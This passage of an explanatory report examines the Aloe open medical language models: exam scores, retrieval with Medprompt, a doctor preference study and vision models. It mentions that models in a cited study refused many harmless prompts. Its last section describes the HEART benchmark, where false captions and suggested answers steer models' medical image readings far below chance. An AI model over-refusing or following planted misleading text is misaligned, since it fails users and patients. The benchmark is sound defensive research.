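Cortés co-authored both papers, but he doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about Aloe or about whether medical models should be open. His public remarks deal with related questions. In January 2022, two years before Aloe, La Vanguardia asked him whether AI can improve democracy (*El analfabetismo digital es patente y creciente*, 2022). He said that it can be useful if it is regulated, but that without regulation it had so far been counterproductive. He also said that people should ask who produces the technology.

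That last concern resembles the worry about concentrated power in the group's papers, although Cortés was arguing for regulation and the papers argue mainly for openness. The group calls for both in the 2024 paper. Cortés also raised the influence of money in an undated interview with Público, *Entrevista a Ulises Cortés*. The headline quotes him as saying that AI could help regulate housing, but that this conflicts with the interests of those who fund the applications.

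He and eight co-authors also made proposals for AI policy in Mexico in *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024). As the title indicates, they want the policy to centre on human rights. Two groups of Mexican experts developed the text collectively, so we can't tell from it which proposals were his.

Cortés said in 2022 that digital illiteracy is evident and growing, a remark La Vanguardia used as its headline. He wasn't talking about medical models, but if he is right, it will be hard to teach the public what these models get wrong, which is one of the main defences in the risk assessment.

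## How good are the models at medicine, and what have others made of them?

The Aloe models score slightly higher on medical exams than the general assistants that Meta and Alibaba made from the same base models. The lead is clearest for the Qwen-based models and almost zero for the large Llama-based one. Doctors who compared answers without knowing which model had written them showed no reliable preference for Aloe.

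### Exam results

Beta's main comparison uses four multiple-choice tests. MedQA has questions from medical board exams, MedMCQA has questions from medical entrance exams, and the medical part of MMLU covers subjects such as anatomy and genetics. HPAI built the fourth test, CareQA, from official Spanish exams as recent as 2024. The other three have circulated for years, so their questions may have been in a base model's pre-training data, a risk that CareQA reduces.

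Gururajan and colleagues evaluated Alpha on these tests and a fifth, PubMedQA, which has questions about research abstracts. They reported an average of 70.25% for Alpha and 68.89% for Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. Alpha led by 1.8 to 2.6 points on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, whose training questions HPAI had used in fine-tuning. On CareQA, which has no training questions, the two models tied at 67.56%.

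Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues published the following averages for Beta, in per cent. The last column shows Aloe with Medprompt, a retrieval method explained below.

| Base model | Base model alone | Instruct version | Aloe Beta | Aloe Beta with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.05 | 67.15 | 67.87 | 77.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.70 | 66.96 | 70.38 | 76.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.37 | 80.76 | 80.88 | 84.82 |
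| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80.95 | 80.34 | 82.54 | 85.68 |

Alibaba's instruct versions of Qwen are a weak baseline for the Qwen-based Aloe models, because they score below Qwen's base models on these exams. The small Aloe model beats the instruct version by 3.4 points but the base model by only 1.7. The large one beats the instruct version by 2.2 points and the base model by 1.6.

Meta's assistant training had the opposite effect, raising Llama's scores by more than 3 points and leaving little for Aloe's training to improve. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suspect that Meta's training data included medical material. The large Llama-based Aloe and Meta's assistant have identical scores, to two decimal places, on both MedQA and MedMCQA. This is unlikely over thousands of questions, so one pair of scores may be a copying error. Either way, a lead of 0.1 points is too small to be meaningful.

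Like Alpha, Beta improved most on benchmarks that had supplied training examples. The large Qwen-based model beat Alibaba's assistant by 4.2 points on MedMCQA, which supplied more than 180,000 of its training examples, but by only 1.3 on CareQA, where each score has a margin of error of about 0.9. The small model led by 6.1 points on MedMCQA and 2.4 on CareQA. Some of the improvement therefore seems to reflect familiarity with particular exams. The CareQA gains are better evidence of broader medical knowledge, although Beta had also trained on Spanish specialist exams from 2013 to 2017.

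Scores also vary by specialty. The large Qwen-based model came first or tied for first in 13 of 17 fields. It answered 92% of allergy questions correctly but only 71% of surgery questions. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues point out that the weaker fields often involve physical contact and equipment, while the stronger ones rely on memorised knowledge.

### How much came from merging

Merging Alpha with other models raised its average score by 5.15 points, but the first 3.73 only brought it level with Meta's assistant, one of the models in the merge. The safety training that followed barely changed the score.

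The clearest example is CareQA, where Aloe scored 60.77% after fine-tuning, almost 7 points below Meta's assistant. Merging raised Aloe's score to 67.74%, practically the same as Meta's.

The medical fine-tuning may still have contributed, since the merged model beat both Meta's assistant and the fine-tuned Aloe on the overall average. But the third model in the merge could also account for some of the gain. Testing a merge of Meta's assistant and the third model, without Aloe's own weights, would have shown whether the fine-tuning helped, but the group's comparison of Alpha variants does not include one.

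The process did little damage to Alpha's general abilities. Alpha beat Meta's assistant on three of six general tests and lost on the other three by no more than 2 points.

### Retrieval with Medprompt

A retrieval system finds relevant material and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. HPAI used Medprompt, which Microsoft had developed and tested with GPT-4. For Beta it worked like this:

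1. A separate model converts the exam question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system uses those numbers to find the five most similar questions in a database of 192,084 worked examples.
2. The system places those five examples, with their step-by-step answers, before the new question.
3. Aloe reasons through the question and picks an option.
4. The system repeats this twenty times, shuffling the options each time, and takes the most common answer.

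Medprompt raised the large Qwen-based model from 82.54% to 85.68%. Smaller models gained more, and the small Llama-based one rose by almost 10 points.

These gains probably overstate how much retrieval would help with a patient's question. All the worked examples come from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA, and the small Llama-based model gained 16 points on MedQA but fewer than 5 on CareQA. A patient's question also has no answer options to shuffle and may not resemble anything in the database. Running the model twenty times per question also takes a lot of computation. In the Alpha tests, five runs used a quarter as much and scored only about a point lower.

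Medprompt also works on models without medical fine-tuning. It raised Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct from 68.89% to 74.72% and Alpha from 70.25% to 76.88%, so Alpha's lead grew by less than one percentage point.

### Aloe and the closed models

Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues wrote in the preprint of the Beta paper, *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025), that the 72-billion-parameter model "matches or outperforms" GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2. They took the closed models' scores from Microsoft's and Google's papers and did not rerun the tests. On MultiMedQA, a weighted average of several exam sets, Aloe scored 77.64%, GPT-4 76.59% and Med-PaLM 2 76.04%. With Medprompt, GPT-4 led Aloe by 83.66% to 81.35%.

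This was a respectable result for a public laboratory, but both closed models date from 2023, and the journal version of the Beta paper appeared in May 2026. Its claim that open models can compete with "the best private alternatives" was therefore out of date when it was published.

In the group's more recent work on images, Guasch-Martí and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a general model from 2025, and reported a score of 81.97% on MultiMedQA. That is more than 4 points above Beta's best model unaided and slightly above the same model with Medprompt. The two studies may have run the test differently, so the gap is approximate. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

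### What doctors preferred

HPAI recruited doctors to judge the models' answers through a mailing list of 13,000 registered doctors in Spain, and 49 took part. The researchers collected 669 health questions from Reddit and had four models answer them: the two large Aloe models and the corresponding assistants from Meta and Alibaba. Each doctor saw a question with two unlabelled answers and chose the better one. The doctors made 695 choices across the six possible pairings of models, and no pairing had a statistically significant winner.

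The abstract of the 2025 preprint described the Aloe models as "often preferred by healthcare professionals". Because the comparisons were nearly even, that description also fits the other models, including Meta's and Alibaba's. The journal version's abstract no longer includes the phrase.

The study could have missed a modest difference between models. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair of models received about 116, and a model would have needed roughly 60% of them for a statistically significant lead. The doctors also saw the questions in a fixed order and answered about 14 on average. If they all started at the top of the list, many of the 669 questions may have received no votes.

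Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that the questions were easy enough for every model to answer well, so the doctors chose by personal taste. They also conclude that current models can give reliable advice on primary care questions. The study can't support that conclusion because the doctors only chose the better of two answers, without judging whether either was correct, so two equally mistaken answers would also have split the vote.

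### Written tasks

Clinical work mostly calls for written text, such as notes, summaries and explanations. The group tested the models on twelve such tasks, scoring most of them with ROUGE-1, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Each of the large Aloe models scored below its instruct counterpart on eight of the twelve tasks, and the small ones on seven. All four Aloe models also scored lower than their counterparts on the open-ended version of CareQA, although three had scored higher on the multiple-choice version.

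ROUGE-1 is a crude measure because it gives low scores to correct answers worded differently from the reference answer. The group therefore also used perplexity, which measures how unlikely the reference answer is according to the model (lower is better). The large Qwen-based Aloe beat Alibaba's assistant on all six perplexity tests, but the large Llama-based one did worse than Meta's on all six. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues write that fine-tuned models improve on their baselines by this measure, which is untrue of their 70-billion-parameter Llama-based model. They call the open-ended results inconclusive overall and recommend such tests only as a basic check.

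### Outside scrutiny

HPAI produced all these Aloe scores itself and also built CareQA. Outsiders contributed the doctors' votes and the peer review at *npj Digital Medicine*, which published the Beta paper. Peer review may have led to some of the changes between the paper's two versions, such as the error margins on exam scores and the more cautious abstract.

The journal version adds a less careful claim, that a separate evaluation found minimal over-refusal. It cites the Egida study, but that study didn't test Aloe, and some of the models it did test came to refuse many harmless prompts.

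If an unconnected laboratory reran the tests, its results would be more useful than another score from HPAI, and the public weights, data and test code make a rerun fairly easy. Better exam scores still wouldn't show that the models help patients. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues say their evaluation doesn't cover prospective clinical trials or long-term patient management, among other things.

### Reading medical images

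The group's later work moved from text to images. In its description of the computing grant, EuroHPC JU set out plans for a model that would answer in several languages, locate findings in an image and help regions with few medical experts. The plans also included tests for bias and toxicity. The resulting Aloe-Vision models can handle locations in images, but the published evaluation has no benchmark for bias or toxicity.

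CareQA-Vision is a new set of 301 exam questions with images, taken from Spain's entrance exams for medical and nursing specialists held between 2020 and 2024. The group translated the questions into English, kept 165 as multiple-choice and turned the other 136 into open questions. Three language models graded the open answers by majority vote, and in a check their grades agreed well with those of human experts.

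| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Open questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B, the starting model | 72.73 | 45.59 |
| Aloe-Vision-72B | 77.58 | 49.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.61 | 74.63 |

Aloe-Vision answered eight more multiple-choice questions correctly than its base model, and five fewer than GPT-5.2. On open questions, GPT-5.2 led by 25 points. A model can use multiple-choice options to eliminate implausible answers or identify one it couldn't have produced alone. Doctors reading a scan aren't given options, so the open questions are closer to their work.

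Aloe-Vision-72B beat GPT-5.2 on some other image tests, including one on pathology slides (71.45% to 68.56%). Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer general model from Alibaba, outscored the smaller Aloe-Vision-7B on nine of ten benchmarks. According to the abstract, the Aloe-Vision models made gains "without compromising general capabilities", but the 7B model's score on a general image test fell from 50.22% to 44.44%, while the 72B model's score rose.

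### Misleading images and prompts

HPAI researchers built the HEART benchmark to measure how easily a wrong label on a medical image, or a mistaken suggestion from the person asking, sways a model's answer. Lopez Cuena, one of the study's five authors, lists it among the papers at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Cortés is not an author.

HEART draws on eight medical datasets, including X-rays, MRI scans and ultrasound. It has 24,311 items, of which 2,979 are unaltered for comparison. The rest add a false caption to the image or the prompt, suggest an answer, or attach a legend that doesn't match the image. The model chooses a label for the whole image in the classification task and the region that contains a finding in the detection task.

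Guasch-Martí and colleagues ran HEART on GPT-5.2, Aloe-Vision and a range of open models. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 41.7% on classification and 25% on detection.

| Task and misleading input | GPT-5.2 | Aloe-Vision-72B | Aloe-Vision-72B after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, none | 70.2 | 63.0 | 66.6 |
| Classification, caption on the image | 6.4 | 3.5 | 16.2 |
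| Classification, caption in the prompt | 10.9 | 8.2 | 51.0 |
| Classification, suggested answer | 38.5 | 75.0 | 63.5 |
| Detection, none | 70.9 | 72.5 | 82.0 |
| Detection, caption on the image | 14.3 | 4.0 | 31.0 |
| Detection, caption in the prompt | 5.3 | 2.9 | 57.0 |
| Detection, suggested answer | 9.7 | 19.7 | 54.3 |
| Detection, wrong legend | 8.7 | 9.4 | 33.1 |

Most of the scores under attack are far below chance. The models must therefore have been following the false text over the evidence in the image, because confusion alone would have pushed their scores towards chance. Even Lingshu-7B, another medical model, which had the highest classification score on unaltered images, fell from 78.8% to 1.2% when the image carried a false caption.

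The extra training was a short second round of fine-tuning on 17,200 misleading examples. All of them used one collection of bone X-rays that is not part of HEART, but much of the improvement carried over to other kinds of image. With a false caption in the prompt, the large model's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 51.0% on classification and from 2.9% to 57.0% on detection. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

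The exception is classification with a suggested answer, where accuracy fell from 75.0% to 63.5% after the extra training. The 75.0% is odd because it is higher than the model's accuracy with no suggestion. Perhaps the model tended to reject suggested answers, which would help whenever the suggestion was wrong, and the extra training weakened that tendency.

The training examples used the same types of attack as the test, so the result shows that resistance transfers to new kinds of image but doesn't show whether it transfers to new types of attack. Even against a familiar attack, the large model misclassified about five out of six images that carried a false caption.
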